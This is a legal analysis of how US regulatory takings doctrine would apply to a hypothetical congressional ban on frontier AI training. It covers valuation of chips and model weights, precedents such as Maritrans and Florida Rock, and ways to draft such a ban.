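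A chip owner facing a temporary ban could quote that limit but might not need to, because chips have such short lives. In a hypothetical cluster, the chips have five useful years left. Without a ban they would earn, in present value, $2.0 billion in the first year and then $1.5 billion, $1.2 billion, $0.8 billion and $0.5 billion, or $6.0 billion in all. A two-year ban starting now that removed 80% of their income while it lasted would cost the owner $2.8 billion, or 47% of the chips' remaining income. For a building with 20 years of equal income ahead of it, the same ban would take about 8%, ignoring discounting. A higher discount rate increases the share lost to a temporary ban, because it reduces the present value of the later, unaffected years more than that of the years lost.

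If a ban is permanent and markets are working normally, the two methods should roughly agree, since a buyer will pay about what the future income is worth. When they disagree, the owner has some choice between them. In *Anaheim Gardens, L.P. v. United States* (2020), the Federal Circuit reversed a trial judge who had insisted on market value. It reasoned that the owners valued their apartments for the future rents, and that judges need flexibility to measure what an owner actually lost. A judge may still disbelieve the resulting figures, as Judge Tapp did five years later.

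### Whether the owner can recover its investment

In *Florida Rock*, the Federal Circuit said that an owner's chance to recoup its investment "cannot be ignored." The trial court later put that investment at $6,000 an acre, including the purchase price, interest and property taxes, adjusted for inflation. A sale at $2,822 an acre would have returned less than half of that investment.

Wade (2013), in *Temporary Takings, Tahoe Sierra, and the Denominator Problem*, argues that when a rule stops an owner from using property, the denominator should be the owner's investment. Wade, an economist who often testified in takings cases, would divide the present value of the property's income by that investment. A ratio above 1 means the investment is profitable. If a rule pushes the ratio below 1, Wade considers the investment destroyed, even if the property could still be sold for a good price. On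 this test, the ratio for Florida Rock's land falls from 1.75 to 0.47.

The ratio shows whether an investment failed, but not how much of the failure the rule caused. An owner who overpaid might have had a ratio below 1 before the rule, while one who bought very cheaply could lose most of the market value and still have a ratio above 1. Recovery of the investment is better used as a check on the change in value. Wade reads the Florida Rock judgment as adopting his denominator, but the trial court also relied on the 73.1% fall in value.

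For chips, the check also has to include what they earned before the ban. Suppose a firm paid $8 billion for chips that earned $5 billion, after running costs, in their first two years. If it then sells them under the ban for $3.6 billion, it has recovered $8.6 billion, slightly more than it paid but a poor return for two years' risk. An expert who compared only the purchase and sale prices would find a $4.4 billion loss.

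### An invented campus

The following figures are invented. A firm worth $100 billion owns a campus worth $10 billion. The chips account for $6 billion of that, the buildings and power supply for $3 billion, and an unreleased model stored there for $1 billion. Congress then forbids frontier training and possession of the model but still allows inference on the chips. The chips fall in value to $3.6 billion, the buildings and power supply fall to $2.7 billion, and the model becomes worthless. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a glut of idled compute that leaves the chips worth $1.2 billion. All values in the table are in billions of dollars.

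| Property measured | Before | After | Share lost | After, with a glut | Share lost, with a glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Chips | 6.0 | 3.6 | 40% | 1.2 | 80% |
| Buildings and power | 3.0 | 2.7 | 10% | 2.7 | 10% |
| Whole campus | 10.0 | 6.3 | 37% | 3.9 | 61% |
| Whole firm | 100.0 | 96.3 | 3.7% | 93.9 | 6.1% |

The ban costs the firm $3.7 billion without the glut and $6.1 billion with it. The glut raises the loss on the campus from about a third to well over half, but hardly changes the firm's percentage loss. The experts' $2.4 billion disagreement over chip prices therefore matters a great deal if the court uses the campus as the unit, but is close to irrelevant if it uses the whole firm.

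Including the model in the campus total is a simplification, since a court may well treat privately held weights separately. Without the model, the campus falls in value from $9 billion to $6.3 billion (a 30% loss), or to $3.9 billion (57%) if there is a glut. Treating the model separately therefore gives the owner a total loss on the model but a weaker claim for the rest of the campus.

When a firm has several assets, the choice of denominator affects both whether the government pays and how much, and a narrower denominator can reduce the payment. If the court treats the model as its own unit and finds a taking only of that, the firm receives $1 billion and bears the other $2.7 billion itself. If the court finds a taking of the whole campus, the firm can claim $3.7 billion.

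Market value and income are also most likely to give different results in a glut. The price of the chips has fallen by 80% because a buyer can rent others so cheaply. But a lab that uses its chips to serve its own customers may still earn much the same income from them, unless competition has forced it to pass on the savings from cheaper computing. Such a lab would want to measure its loss by market value, while the government would ask for its accounts in order to measure the loss by income. A cloud company that earns its income by renting out chips would show a heavy loss by either method.

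### Dates, costs and uncertain profits

The values in the table depend on the valuation date the expert uses. Courts normally value property on the date of the taking, but markets react to a ban before it takes effect. Suppose the chips were worth $6 billion before anyone expected a ban, $5 billion on the last day before it took effect, and $3.6 billion the day after. The loss is 28% if the expert starts from the $5 billion value. The owner would argue that the ban also caused the earlier $1 billion drop, which makes the loss 40%. In eminent domain cases, courts generally ignore a fall in price caused by the government's own plans, and the owner has a good argument for the same treatment here.

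Hindsight is also a problem, because these cases take so long that an expert often knows what happened next. The apartment owners filed their claims in the 1990s, and Tapp ruled 31 years after the first complaint. In 2020 the Federal Circuit declined to adopt a general rule favoring old forecasts over real data, and left trial judges to decide which suits the case. After an AI ban, real data could help either side. If rents collapsed and then recovered, the government would want to use the recovery, and the owner would want to use the price on the first day of the ban.

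Repeal can raise a similar dispute. Some of the apartment owners, believing the restrictions were permanent, had signed long agreements to keep rents low before Congress lifted them. Dyk held that the law's short life did not count against those owners, because they had acted reasonably given what they knew. A firm that sold its chips at rock-bottom prices during a glut, a year before Congress repealed the ban, could make the same argument, but a firm that kept its chips could not, and its loss might turn out to be small.

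The value after the ban should also be reduced by the cost of converting the property to its remaining use. Suppose the chips in the example would be worth $4 billion once they were doing inference, but new software, lost time and better outside connections would cost $0.4 billion. A buyer would then pay $3.6 billion. A government expert who left out the conversion cost would report a loss of 33% rather than 40%.

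Owners make the same mistake when they estimate the property's value before the ban. As Dyk recalled in a separate opinion in *CCA Associates*, the owner in *Forest Properties* gave evidence of what its lots would be worth once developed but left out the cost of developing them, and the Federal Circuit held that it had failed to prove its loss. The owner of a half-built campus could easily do the same. If the campus would be worth $10 billion when finished and needs another $4 billion of work, it is worth about $6 billion today, and less if the work might run late.

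The unreleased model is the hardest asset to price, because it has no customers yet and labs rarely sell such things. One way to reach $1 billion is to suppose an even chance that the model brings in $2.5 billion after running costs, an even chance that it brings in nothing, and a launch cost of $0.25 billion:

(0.5 × 2.5) − 0.25 = 1.0

An expert who assumes the model will succeed gets $2.25 billion instead. *Florida Rock* doesn't support that assumption. The court there counted real offers from speculators, whereas the assumption of success would be the owner's own forecast. Signed contracts for the model would be much better evidence, as would income from the firm's previous model. Training cost is weak evidence, because labs sometimes spend a great deal on a model that disappoints.

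### When the ban makes other property more valuable

Suppose the firm also owns older models that were already on sale and worth $20 billion before the ban. The ban prevents successors from making them obsolete, so their value rises to $22 billion. The campus has still lost 37% of its value, but the $2 billion gain offsets part of the firm's $3.7 billion loss. The firm's overall loss falls from 3.7% to 1.7%, or from 6.1% to 4.1% if there is a glut. If the older models had gained $5 billion and there were no glut, the firm would be $1.3 billion better off under the ban, but it could still truthfully tell the court that the campus had lost more than a third of its value.

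Only a denominator wide enough to include the older models captures this gain. The government could instead argue that the gain is an offsetting benefit. In *Cienega Gardens*, Dyk held that courts must count such benefits when deciding whether there has been a taking, not just when setting compensation. He relied on *Penn Central*, where the railroad could move its building rights to other lots. But the benefits in both cases were part of the legal scheme, and Congress had designed those in *Cienega Gardens* to soften the restriction on the same apartments. A rise in the price of an older model is a side effect in the market. Dyk also distinguished an earlier case in which the government had offered a landowner different coal land in exchange for land the owner could no longer mine. That offer was a way to compensate for a taking, so it didn't count in deciding whether a taking had occurred.

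The government would do better to argue for a wider unit under *Murr*, where one factor is the restriction's effect on the owner's other holdings. This argument is good when the same firm sells the older models and planned to replace them with models trained on the campus. It doesn't work against a cloud company that owns chips but no models.

Proving an offsetting benefit is another obstacle for the government. According to Moore, once the owner shows the harm, the government must prove the existence and value of any benefit. Her panel did not count the chance to sell the New Orleans apartments at market value as a benefit, because the trial court had found such a sale too uncertain. Dyk disagreed, and would have left the burden on the owner throughout. If Moore's view prevails, the government would need the firm's price lists and customer contracts to show that its older models had gained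 value, and would have to separate the ban's effect from ordinary growth in demand.

A wide denominator can also hurt the government's case. The table assumes that the rest of the firm keeps its value, but investors in a frontier lab are paying largely for models it has not trained yet. A ban might cut the company's market value by $40 billion, a 40% loss measured against the whole firm. The government would reply that most of this loss is expected profit, which isn't property. The firm would say that if the government counts gains across the whole company, it should count losses too. That is a fair point, and it may persuade a cautious government lawyer to accept the campus as the denominator.

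### Errors in an expert's report

The experts' reports in *Anaheim Gardens* show how flawed calculations can defeat an owner's claim. Wade, who had prepared the owners' calculations, died before the trial, so another economist, Robert Trout, had to defend them. Tapp found two different formulas, which Trout insisted meant the same thing. One chart lacked a column of figures, so Tapp could not reproduce the totals. Wade had subtracted the principal of the owners' mortgages but not the interest, which Trout admitted he had never seen done before. Wade had also used later rental data for the value without the restriction but earlier expectations for the value with it. This favored the owners, because only the value without the restriction reflected years of rising rents. Tapp called Trout's use of economic terms "a master class in obfuscation." The government's expert had used property values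 throughout, and information from the same period.

An expert on AI assets could also mistakenly use the purchase price instead of the value before the ban, because the invoice is easy to find. If the chips in the example cost $8 billion two years earlier and were worth $6 billion just before the ban, the fall to $3.6 billion is a 40% loss. Measuring from the purchase price would give 55%, because it would include the $2 billion decline that happened before the ban.

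The value after the ban must come from a lawful use. Suppose a foreign lab offers $4.8 billion for the chips to train a frontier model, but the statute forbids exporting them. A government expert who relied on that offer would wrongly put the loss at 20%. If exports were legal, the offer would be good evidence of the chips' value, whatever the buyer planned to do abroad.

Experts can also count one loss twice. A company's value already includes the value of its chips, so an expert who adds the fall in chip prices to the fall in the company's value double-counts the loss on the chips. Adding lost rents to lost market value is the same mistake, because a chip's market price mostly reflects the rents it is expected to earn.

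Either side may also switch denominators partway through a calculation. An owner might claim a 100% loss, which is true of the model, and then ask for $3.7 billion, which is the loss on the campus. A government expert might subtract the older models' $2 billion gain from the campus's $3.7 billion loss and divide by the campus's $10 billion value, for a loss of 17%. That figure counts the gain on the older models but leaves their value out of the denominator.

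Even a specialist can make this mistake. In the 2013 article, Wade calculates that landowners at Lake Tahoe who could have earned 15% a year elsewhere lost 49% of their sale value by waiting 32 months. At that rate, compounded monthly, $1.00 grows to about $1.49 over the 32 months. An owner who receives only $1.00 at the end is 49 cents short of $1.49, a loss of 33%. Wade got 49% by dividing the missing interest by the original dollar.

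## Weighing a partial loss

Once experts have told the court what percentage of the property's value was lost, the judge must decide whether the government owes compensation. Unless the loss is total, the judge must apply the *Penn Central* test, and the Supreme Court has never said how much each of its three factors should count. In *Penn Central* itself, Justice Brennan described such decisions as "essentially ad hoc, factual inquiries."

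### How the factors combine

Schall (2003), writing for the Federal Circuit in *Maritrans Inc. v. United States*, explained that an owner's expectations help its case only if it bought the property relying on the absence of the rule it now challenges. To assess the character of the government's action, a judge considers how much harm the restricted activity does, how valuable it is to society, and how easily someone could prevent the harm. The judge weighs these facts with the other *Penn Central* factors, whereas under the nuisance exception in *Lucas*, much the same facts can defeat a claim outright.

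A single factor can defeat an owner's claim but is rarely enough to win it. In *Monsanto*, the claim over the company's later data failed because the company could no longer reasonably expect secrecy, so the data's value didn't matter. The Ohio Supreme Court reasoned similarly in April 2026, according to Inverse Condemnation's *Penn Central*, a property lawyer's running digest of cases. Ohio had shut down a company's underground injection wells after earthquakes. The company lost because it worked in a heavily regulated business and knew when it bought the property that more regulation might follow.

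A small loss can be just as damaging to a claim. Inverse Condemnation's *Of DIBEs, Rose Acre Farms IV, and Cienega X* (2011), published while the appeal in *CCA Associates* was pending, reported that the trial judge in that New Orleans apartment case had found a taking even after recalculating the loss at 18%. Judge Moore and the other appeal judges reversed that finding.

### Losses and outcomes

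No fixed percentage of lost value makes a regulation a taking. The table lists some well-known cases in order of the share of value lost. Courts found total takings in *Loveladies* and the final *Lost Tree* decision, and they decided *Hadacheck* and *Euclid* decades before the Penn Central test existed.

| Case | Property | Share lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Murr* (Supreme Court, 2017) | Two river lots | 9% | No taking |
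| *Maritrans* (Federal Circuit, 2003) | Eight oil barges | 13.1% | No taking |
| *CCA Associates* (Federal Circuit, 2011) | Apartment complex | 18% | No taking |
| *Concrete Pipe* (Supreme Court, 1993) | Shareholders' equity | 46% | No taking |
| *Lost Tree* (trial court, 2011) | Swamp and nearby land | 58.4% | No taking, but reversed over the unit |
| *Florida Rock* (trial court, 1999) | Wetland with limestone | 73.1% | Taking |
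| *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (Supreme Court, 1926) | Land zoned for housing | 75% | No taking |
| *Yancey* (Federal Circuit, 1990) | Turkey flock | 77% | Taking |
| *Formanek* (trial court, 1992) | Wetland | 88% | Taking |
| *Rith Energy* (Federal Circuit, 2001) | Coal leases | 91% | No taking |
| *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (Supreme Court, 1915) | Brickyard | 92.5% | No taking |
| *Cienega Gardens* (Federal Circuit, 2003) | Apartment complexes | 96% | Taking |
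| *Loveladies* (Federal Circuit, 1994) | Wetland house lots | Over 99% | Taking |
| *Lost Tree* (Federal Circuit, 2015) | Swamp alone | 99.4% | Taking |

No owner in the table won with a loss below 73.1%, and between 73.1% and 96% some owners won and others lost. The two oldest cases, which government lawyers like to cite, are weaker authority than their percentages suggest. *Hadacheck* concerned a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a district that had filled with houses, and the Supreme Court decided it seven years before it first accepted that a regulation could be a taking. *Euclid* was a challenge to zoning in general under the Due Process Clause, and the owner had not applied for permission to build anything.

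Even the percentages are open to dispute. In *Maritrans Inc. v. United States*, the barge case, trial judge Hodges put the *Hadacheck* loss at 87.5%. The brickmaker said his land was worth $800,000 with its clay and $60,000 without it, a loss of 92.5%, which is the figure the Supreme Court later used. Hodges also wrote that his court had relied on losses above 85% before finding a regulatory taking. But 85% is not a minimum, because the owners in *Florida Rock* and *Yancey* won awards for smaller losses.

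*Yancey* and *Rith Energy* are the most useful pair because the same appeals court awarded compensation only to the owner with the smaller loss. The Yanceys bred turkeys in an area that the Agriculture Department quarantined during a bird flu outbreak. Their flock was healthy, but the quarantine stopped them from selling the eggs for hatching, and they had to send the birds to slaughter. Schall later explained that it would have been unfair to make them bear the loss when their birds did not pose the risk. Rith Energy lost more of its property's value, but regulators had revoked its permit because mining the coal was likely to pollute the local water with acid. The company had also already sold some of the coal at a profit.

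### The oil barges

*Maritrans* is the closest precedent for an AI ban because it concerned expensive equipment that Congress barred from its main use after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In 1987 Maritrans paid about $240 million for a fleet of tugs and tank barges, most of them single-hulled, to carry oil between American ports. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set a date for each existing single-hulled vessel, based on its size and age, after which it could not carry oil in American waters without a second hull.

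Maritrans sued in 1996 over 37 barges and later dropped 22 of them. The trial court examined only eight of the remaining 15, which faced retirement between 2002 and 2005. The company had sold five of the eight, lost one in a collision, and was adding second hulls to the other two at about $14 million each.

The government argued that Maritrans had no property at stake because the company was claiming a right to use public waterways, which belong to the nation. Schall rejected this argument because the company could still sell, move and alter its barges, and a rule about where they could carry oil did not make them any less its property. He compared the barges to the swordfishing boat and nets in *Conti*. He also rejected the government's argument that the Takings Clause does not protect personal property in the same way as land, and agreed with the trial court that the barges were not a nuisance.

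Maritrans then tried to divide its property by time, arguing that each barge would be useless after its retirement date and so the government had taken 100% of those later years. Schall rejected this, following *Rith Energy*, where the court had refused to ignore the coal that the company had already mined. He treated the barges as the property and included the years in which Maritrans had used them.

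To measure the partial loss, Hodges accepted the company's own measure, lost profits over the barges' remaining lives. He compared the $93.8 million that Maritrans claimed as the value without the act with the $81.5 million it had received from sales, insurance and operations during the phase-out. In millions of dollars:

(93.8 − 81.5) ÷ 93.8 = 13.1%

This percentage is less reliable than it looks. By Hodges's figures for individual barges, one of the two rebuilt barges lost about 50% of its value and the other about 31%, while four of the five sold barges gained between 5% and 22%. A law that shortened a barge's life is unlikely to have made the barge more valuable. Hodges's chart labels the values without the act as profits after 2005, but the values with the act include profits earned before then. If the labels are right, the calculation understates the loss, since Maritrans would have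 earned the earlier profits without the act too. When those profits are left out, the five barges sold for $13.7 million against $43.0 million in expected profits, a loss of 68%.

Maritrans did not make that argument on appeal. Schall noted that the company offered no other analysis of its own numbers and only repeated that it had lost 100% of the barges' lives after retirement. It had focused on arguing for a narrower denominator and did not challenge the trial court's arithmetic. Schall also accepted the single figure for all eight barges without discussing the differences among them. An AI firm with one badly affected cluster and several others in good condition should therefore insist on separate calculations, because a court may otherwise average the losses and weaken the firm's best claim.

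Maritrans won on expectations. The Coast Guard had proposed a double-hull rule in 1980, but a National Academy of Sciences study effectively ended the discussion in 1981, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 1982. Industry witnesses and Coast Guard officers testified about this history. Both courts agreed that when the company bought the fleet in 1987, it could reasonably expect to use the barges for their full working lives, which Schall put at 60 years.

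The claim failed anyway, because the other two factors favored the government. Maritrans had either used the barges for about ten years after the act passed or sold them for, on average, about 92% of what it had paid. The act applied to the whole industry and involved no physical invasion. Maritrans argued that Congress had acted for political reasons, but Schall refused to reweigh the evidence Congress had considered. He also thought it fair that the companies that profited from carrying oil and created the risk of spills should pay to prevent them.

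Maritrans could have tried to pursue its claim over the other seven barges, because Schall held that the trial court should have considered them too. But its chairman, Stephen Van Dyck, said the company did not plan to appeal, according to the shipping news site MarineLink. He described the lawsuit as a duty to shareholders and stressed that Maritrans was committed to rebuilding its whole single-hull fleet.

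### Where chips differ from barges

A chip loses its value far faster than a barge. The longest phase-out for the barges in the Maritrans lawsuit, about 15 years, was a quarter of a 60-year working life. A quarter of a server's expected six years is only 18 months. An AI ban that took effect on enactment would give owners none of the time that let Maritrans recover its money. The purchase date also matters more for chips because they age so quickly. A firm that had used its chips for three years might already have recovered most of their cost, while one that took delivery the month before the ban would have recovered nothing.

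Chips have better alternative uses than barges, which helps the government. Maritrans told the court that a barge that could not carry oil had no commercial use and negligible scrap value. An AI firm couldn't say that about a chip that can serve customers with an existing model the same week a ban takes effect. If courts treated a barge as valuable because its owner could spend $14 million on a second hull, they would surely count a use for chips that requires mostly new software.

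But a barge owner could at least pay to return to its old business. Schall emphasized that Congress had set a condition for carrying oil and left shippers free to meet it. An AI firm could not make frontier training lawful by adding anything to its cluster, unless the statute created a license, such as the charter in the Sanders-Casar bill, and the firm could get one.

The timing of the ban would also affect resale prices. The Oil Pollution Act retired different barges in different years, so owners did not have to sell them all at once, and Maritrans found buyers at reasonable prices. An abrupt AI ban would release a large share of the world's chips for other work within a few months. A government that relied on *Maritrans* would have to explain why chip prices should hold up as well as barge prices did.

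### Both sides' best case

In the invented campus example, the chips lost 40% of their value in a normal market and 80% in a glut, while the campus as a whole lost 37% and 61%. The government would argue that the denominator is the whole campus and that the loss should be measured in a normal market. That gives a loss of 37%, about half the smallest loss in the table that led to payment, and *Maritrans* suggests that even a strong showing on expectations would not compensate for a loss that small.

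The government would add that the ban applied to every developer, that it prevented a serious danger, and that the developers stood to profit from creating that danger. Unlike under *Lucas*, it would not have to prove that each banned system was a nuisance, because Schall left the assessment of risk to Congress. It could also cite the developers' public warnings about advanced AI as evidence of danger, and argue from them that the developers should have expected regulation.

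The owner would argue that the denominator is the chips alone and that a glut would depress their price. The resulting 80% loss would be larger than the losses that led to payment in *Florida Rock* and *Yancey*, and it would involve personal property, as *Yancey* did. The owner would also say that a rule affecting perhaps five companies is general in form but not in effect, especially if one of them could get a charter and carry on. If its training runs had passed every safety test, the owner would compare itself to the Yanceys, whose turkeys were healthy. The comparison is imperfect because a test could show whether a turkey was infected, but nobody can yet show with similar confidence that a much more capable model will be safe.

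On expectations, the owner can point to a parallel with the abandoned Coast Guard proposal. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A firm that bought its chips later that year could argue that the government had dropped even light federal oversight. The argument would be weaker for chips bought after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026, though a bill with little chance of passing gives buyers little warning.

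The outcome is hardest to predict when the loss is around 60%. In 1994 the Federal Circuit sent *Florida Rock* back to the trial court and told the judge to consider a partial taking, although the offers it pointed to implied a loss of only about 62%, so it evidently did not think a claim for a loss of that size was hopeless. An owner with such a loss would probably need both strong expectations and some unfairness in the ban, such as no time to adjust or an exemption for a competitor. The government should win if the owner's expectations were weak, or if the ban treated everyone alike and allowed a reasonable transition. At 40%, the government should win in nearly every case.

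### The TikTok law

The United States has already faced a takings claim for banning a technology on national security grounds. An April 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok to an owner outside China and other designated countries, or lose access to the American market. TikTok claimed a total taking, arguing that the Chinese government would not permit a sale. The U.S. government replied that TikTok could still sell its assets for what they were worth.

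In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because a sale might save much of the value, and it blamed China for the difficulty of selling. The next month the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge without deciding whether it was a taking, so neither court worked through the Penn Central factors.

Defenders of the TikTok law have a more ambitious argument that would work even if the loss were complete. They concede that the denominator should be TikTok's American business, because no owner would expect an American law to govern its property abroad. An AI firm could use the same reasoning to ask a court to leave its foreign data centers out of the denominator.

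They would then decide the case on expectations, based on whether the government has long pursued the same purpose and whether this business should have expected the method it used. Protecting national security is an old purpose, and import bans and forced sales are familiar methods. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), engineers lost their contracts in Libya when President Reagan imposed sanctions. The Federal Circuit found no taking, partly because relations with Libya were already visibly poor when the engineers signed. In *Holliday Amusement v. South Carolina* (2007), the Fourth Circuit refused to compensate the owner of video poker machines that had been legal for decades before the state banned them, because gambling had always been a controversial and closely regulated business.

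If the factors were evenly balanced, these defenders would let weak expectations outweigh even a 100% loss. Otherwise, they argue, the government might have to pay drug dealers whenever it outlawed a new drug. That rule would help a government that ordered developers to delete their models.

The argument suits TikTok better than it suits an American AI lab. A ban on frontier training would serve a familiar purpose by a new method. Federal law has long restricted exports of encryption software and, more recently, advanced chips, but it has rarely forbidden American companies to run computations on their own computers in the United States. The nearest example may be the nuclear licensing in *Allied-General*, which began long before the plant was built. ByteDance also had specific warning, because Trump tried in 2020 to force it to sell TikTok.

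The defenders answer that courts should not require close precedents for a new industry, because then nobody could regulate it for the first time without paying compensation. This concern is reasonable, but taken far enough it would mean that a firm in a new industry could never rely on the absence of regulation. Maritrans relied on that absence, and the courts agreed that it was entitled to do so.

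### Calls to replace the test

Few people admire the Penn Central test. Judge Stephanos Bibas, concurring in the Jersey City rental case, *Nekrilov*, called regulatory takings law "a mess." *Federal Circuit's Economic Failings Undo the Penn Central Test*, an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, argues that the Federal Circuit, which would hear an AI claim, took one position on how to measure a temporary loss in 2003 and later reversed it. The two very different percentages in *CCA Associates* partly support that criticism.

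The Civitas Institute goes beyond fixing the arithmetic and attacks the separation of regulatory from physical takings as "a distinction with no constitutional or logical pedigree." It treats nuisance and monopoly as the main reasons to restrict private dealings without paying compensation. If courts abandoned the distinction, the denominator would lose most of its importance, because the government must pay for a physical taking however small the share taken. The owner of the hypothetical campus could claim its $3.7 billion without proving that a 37% loss was too much, and the dispute would mostly be about whether frontier training was a nuisance.

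The best defense of the test is that a fixed rule would often give a worse answer. A rule that compensated owners who lost more than 75% of their property's value, for example, would have paid Rith Energy for coal that threatened the water supply, while an 80% threshold would have denied the Yanceys compensation. Judges can also consider facts that no rule-maker foresaw, such as earthquakes caused by injection wells. But owners and governments have to plan without knowing the result, and for an AI ban, that uncertainty could involve many billions of dollars on either side.

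Clearer rules would not necessarily help owners. In *Per Se Non-Takings*, Davidson and Mulvaney accept that owners usually do better under fixed rules and governments under the Penn Central test. But they collect many cases in which courts have used fixed rules to deny payment, including for emergencies, law enforcement and national security. A court that replaced the balancing test with a firm exception for national security could end most AI claims before anyone calculated the percentage of value lost. Davidson and Mulvaney are wary of rigid rules, whether they favor owners or governments, because such rules tend to acquire exceptions that bring back the old arguments.

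They also think it plausible that the present Supreme Court will soon reject the Penn Central test, given its willingness to overturn other landmark cases from the same period. Justice Thomas has been asking the Court to reconsider regulatory takings since *Murr*. In 2021 he dissented when it refused to hear a case from Hawaii in which a developer had won before a jury and then lost on appeal. He wanted the Court to say either that regulatory takings do not exist or when one occurs. An AI owner would have no regulatory takings claim if the Court abolished the doctrine, but might do well under a clearer test.

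So far the Court has mostly declined to act. It refused two petitions from New York landlords, one about the nature of the Penn Central test, and Inverse Condemnation noted that only Justice Gorsuch would have heard them. In June 2025 it turned away landlords who said a pandemic ban on evictions in Los Angeles was a physical taking. Thomas (2025) dissented in *GHP Management Corporation v. City of Los Angeles*, and Gorsuch joined him. A ruling for those landlords could have moved more regulations from the balancing test into the category where the size of the loss doesn't matter. The Court also refused the California water case, which the Washington Legal Foundation had hoped it would use to overhaul regulatory takings law generally. According to Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split*, it has also declined to decide whether the police power is exempt from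 the Takings Clause, a question that divides the lower courts and would matter a great deal to an AI ban.

A more modest change could come through procedure. In a petition dated June 20, 2026, a New York landlord called Tedford's Tenancy asked the Supreme Court whether judges may dismiss a regulatory takings claim as premature when the available administrative relief could not reduce the owner's loss (reproduced in Inverse Condemnation, *New Cert Petition*, 2026). Shapiro and Burrus (2026) supported the landlord in August in *Brief of the Manhattan Institute and Professor James W. Ely Jr*. A decision in the landlord's favor would make it harder for judges to dismiss an AI firm's claim as premature and have it wait for a new agency that had no power to help it.

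Under existing law, when a firm can sue could depend on the ban's wording. Schall let Maritrans sue over barges whose retirement dates were still years away, because Congress had fixed the dates and left officials no discretion, and the barges had lost value as soon as the act passed. A firm facing a fixed limit on training operations could make the same argument on the day of enactment. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, however, a firm hoping for a charter might have to apply for one before suing, while its chips kept losing value.

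## Drafting a ban that leaves real uses

Congress could avoid many of these disputes by leaving owners uses that someone will pay for, because a firm that still earns a good income from its chips has a weak claim. But a use that keeps a training cluster valuable also keeps it in working order, so its owner could later use it for forbidden training again. No court has reviewed an AI ban written with this trade-off in mind, so a drafter has to reason from cases about land, pesticides and oil.

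### Lawful uses and licenses

The easiest clause to write lists what owners may do with their chips, such as run existing models, train models below a stated scale and do scientific simulation. The government could then cite the statute to show that the chips have a lawful use, which would defeat most claims of a total taking. The safety risk is that Congress may list a use that later proves dangerous.

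A list of permitted uses fails if another clause overrides it. A statute might permit inference on existing models but also forbid anyone to possess a system that could lead to superintelligence. An owner couldn't tell which clause governed its best model, so the drafter should say which one prevails. The regulator could also certify particular versions of a model as lawful for a fixed period, perhaps two years. Unlike the letters in *McCutchen*, the certificate would have to bind the regulator, so withdrawing it early might cost the government money.

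A list of permitted uses can also include one that a particular owner cannot carry out. In the Florida Keys, the zoning for an island belonging to the Shands family allowed one house per 10 acres, according to Keys Weekly's *SUPREME COURT SAYS NO*. The island had 7.9 acres, so the family was left with camping and beekeeping. A ban that allowed medium-sized training only at approved sites would likewise rule out that training for a firm whose site could not qualify.

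Licenses let a regulator judge projects one at a time, but chips lose value while officials deliberate. The chips in the earlier example had $6.0 billion of income ahead of them, $2.0 billion of it in the first year, so leaving them idle for that year while awaiting a license would lose the owner a third of the total. Agencies can also miss their deadlines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Case comment* recounts that the Lake Tahoe agency stopped most building on sensitive land in 1981 while it prepared a regional plan, then missed its 1983 deadline.

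Congress could treat an application as approved if officials don't respond within 60 days. Limiting this rule to inference and small training runs would be safer, because otherwise a dangerous run might become lawful just because an office was short of staff. For larger projects, the government could pay the owner a daily rent until officials decide.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has an unusual weakness: a medium-sized run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. If the Chinese inspector refused an American firm, the U.S. government might blame China for the loss, as the D.C. Circuit did in the TikTok case. The firm could answer that Congress had given a foreign official the veto. The draft would also let the coalition's technical staff presume approval for work such as medical AI. Owners could rely on that presumption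 more safely if Congress wrote it into the statute.

### Wind-downs, exemptions and resale

A wind-down period gives owners time to recover their investment, as the phase-out did for Maritrans's barges, and it spreads sales of used equipment over a longer period. But allowing one for frontier training itself would be reckless, because every lab would have a reason to hurry its training before the deadline. In 90 days, the cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^25 training operations, some 60 times MIRI's limit.

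Congress could instead stop frontier training at once and phase in the other burdens, such as moving chips or changing networks. The MIRI draft allows 120 days to register and consolidate clusters. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version in which clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents have 10 days and those above 10,000 have a further 30. A large data center could normally stay where it is, which makes these deadlines less harsh. But a government that ended training on the first day could not claim to have given owners the years of continued use in their old business that Maritrans got.

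A hardship exemption helps an owner whom the general rule hits unusually hard, such as a start-up that received its chips a week before the vote. It can prevent the extreme losses that lead to successful takings claims. But if the exemption allowed these owners to train frontier models, the firms in the worst financial trouble would be doing the riskiest work. A guaranteed buyer for the chips or a government contract for inference would help them without that danger.

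Exemptions fail when officials won't grant them. After the city of Marathon refused the Shands family a dock, the family asked the city for relief. In 2007 a special master, an official appointed to hear the application, recommended that the city buy the island for $3 million or allow one house. The city council rejected both options 3–2. The family sued, and nearly two decades later a court held that the city had taken their property. A statute could avoid this by making such a recommendation binding unless the agency buys the property within a fixed time.

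If owners can sell or lease their chips, the chips go to firms with more use for them, and the transactions produce prices that a court can rely on. But someone could buy chips from many sellers and assemble a hidden cluster. The MIRI draft would require owners to give 14 days' notice of every transfer. By default, the coalition would approve sales within member countries and refuse sales elsewhere. Nobody could resell parts from broken or surplus hardware without permission.

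A drafter who relies on resale has to make sure that buyers have some lawful use for the chips, because the right to sell them is worth little otherwise. In *Lost Tree*, the government argued that the company's ability to sell its swamp was itself an economic use. The Federal Circuit disagreed in 2015, reasoning that a sale doesn't count when the land has no underlying economic use.

### An administrative route to compensation

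In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system that required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their data before they could go to court. Musser recommends a similar system for AI disclosure rules, which he thinks would make a court less likely to strike down the whole statute or second-guess the amount an arbitrator awarded.

The same procedure would suit model weights that the law requires developers to delete. If the statute promised payment for each deleted model, nobody would have to litigate whether the weights were a separate denominator. Payment might also improve safety, because a developer that expects it has less reason to hide a copy. But labs might finish expensive models just before the ban to claim payment for them, so the drafter would need an early cut-off date for eligible spending.

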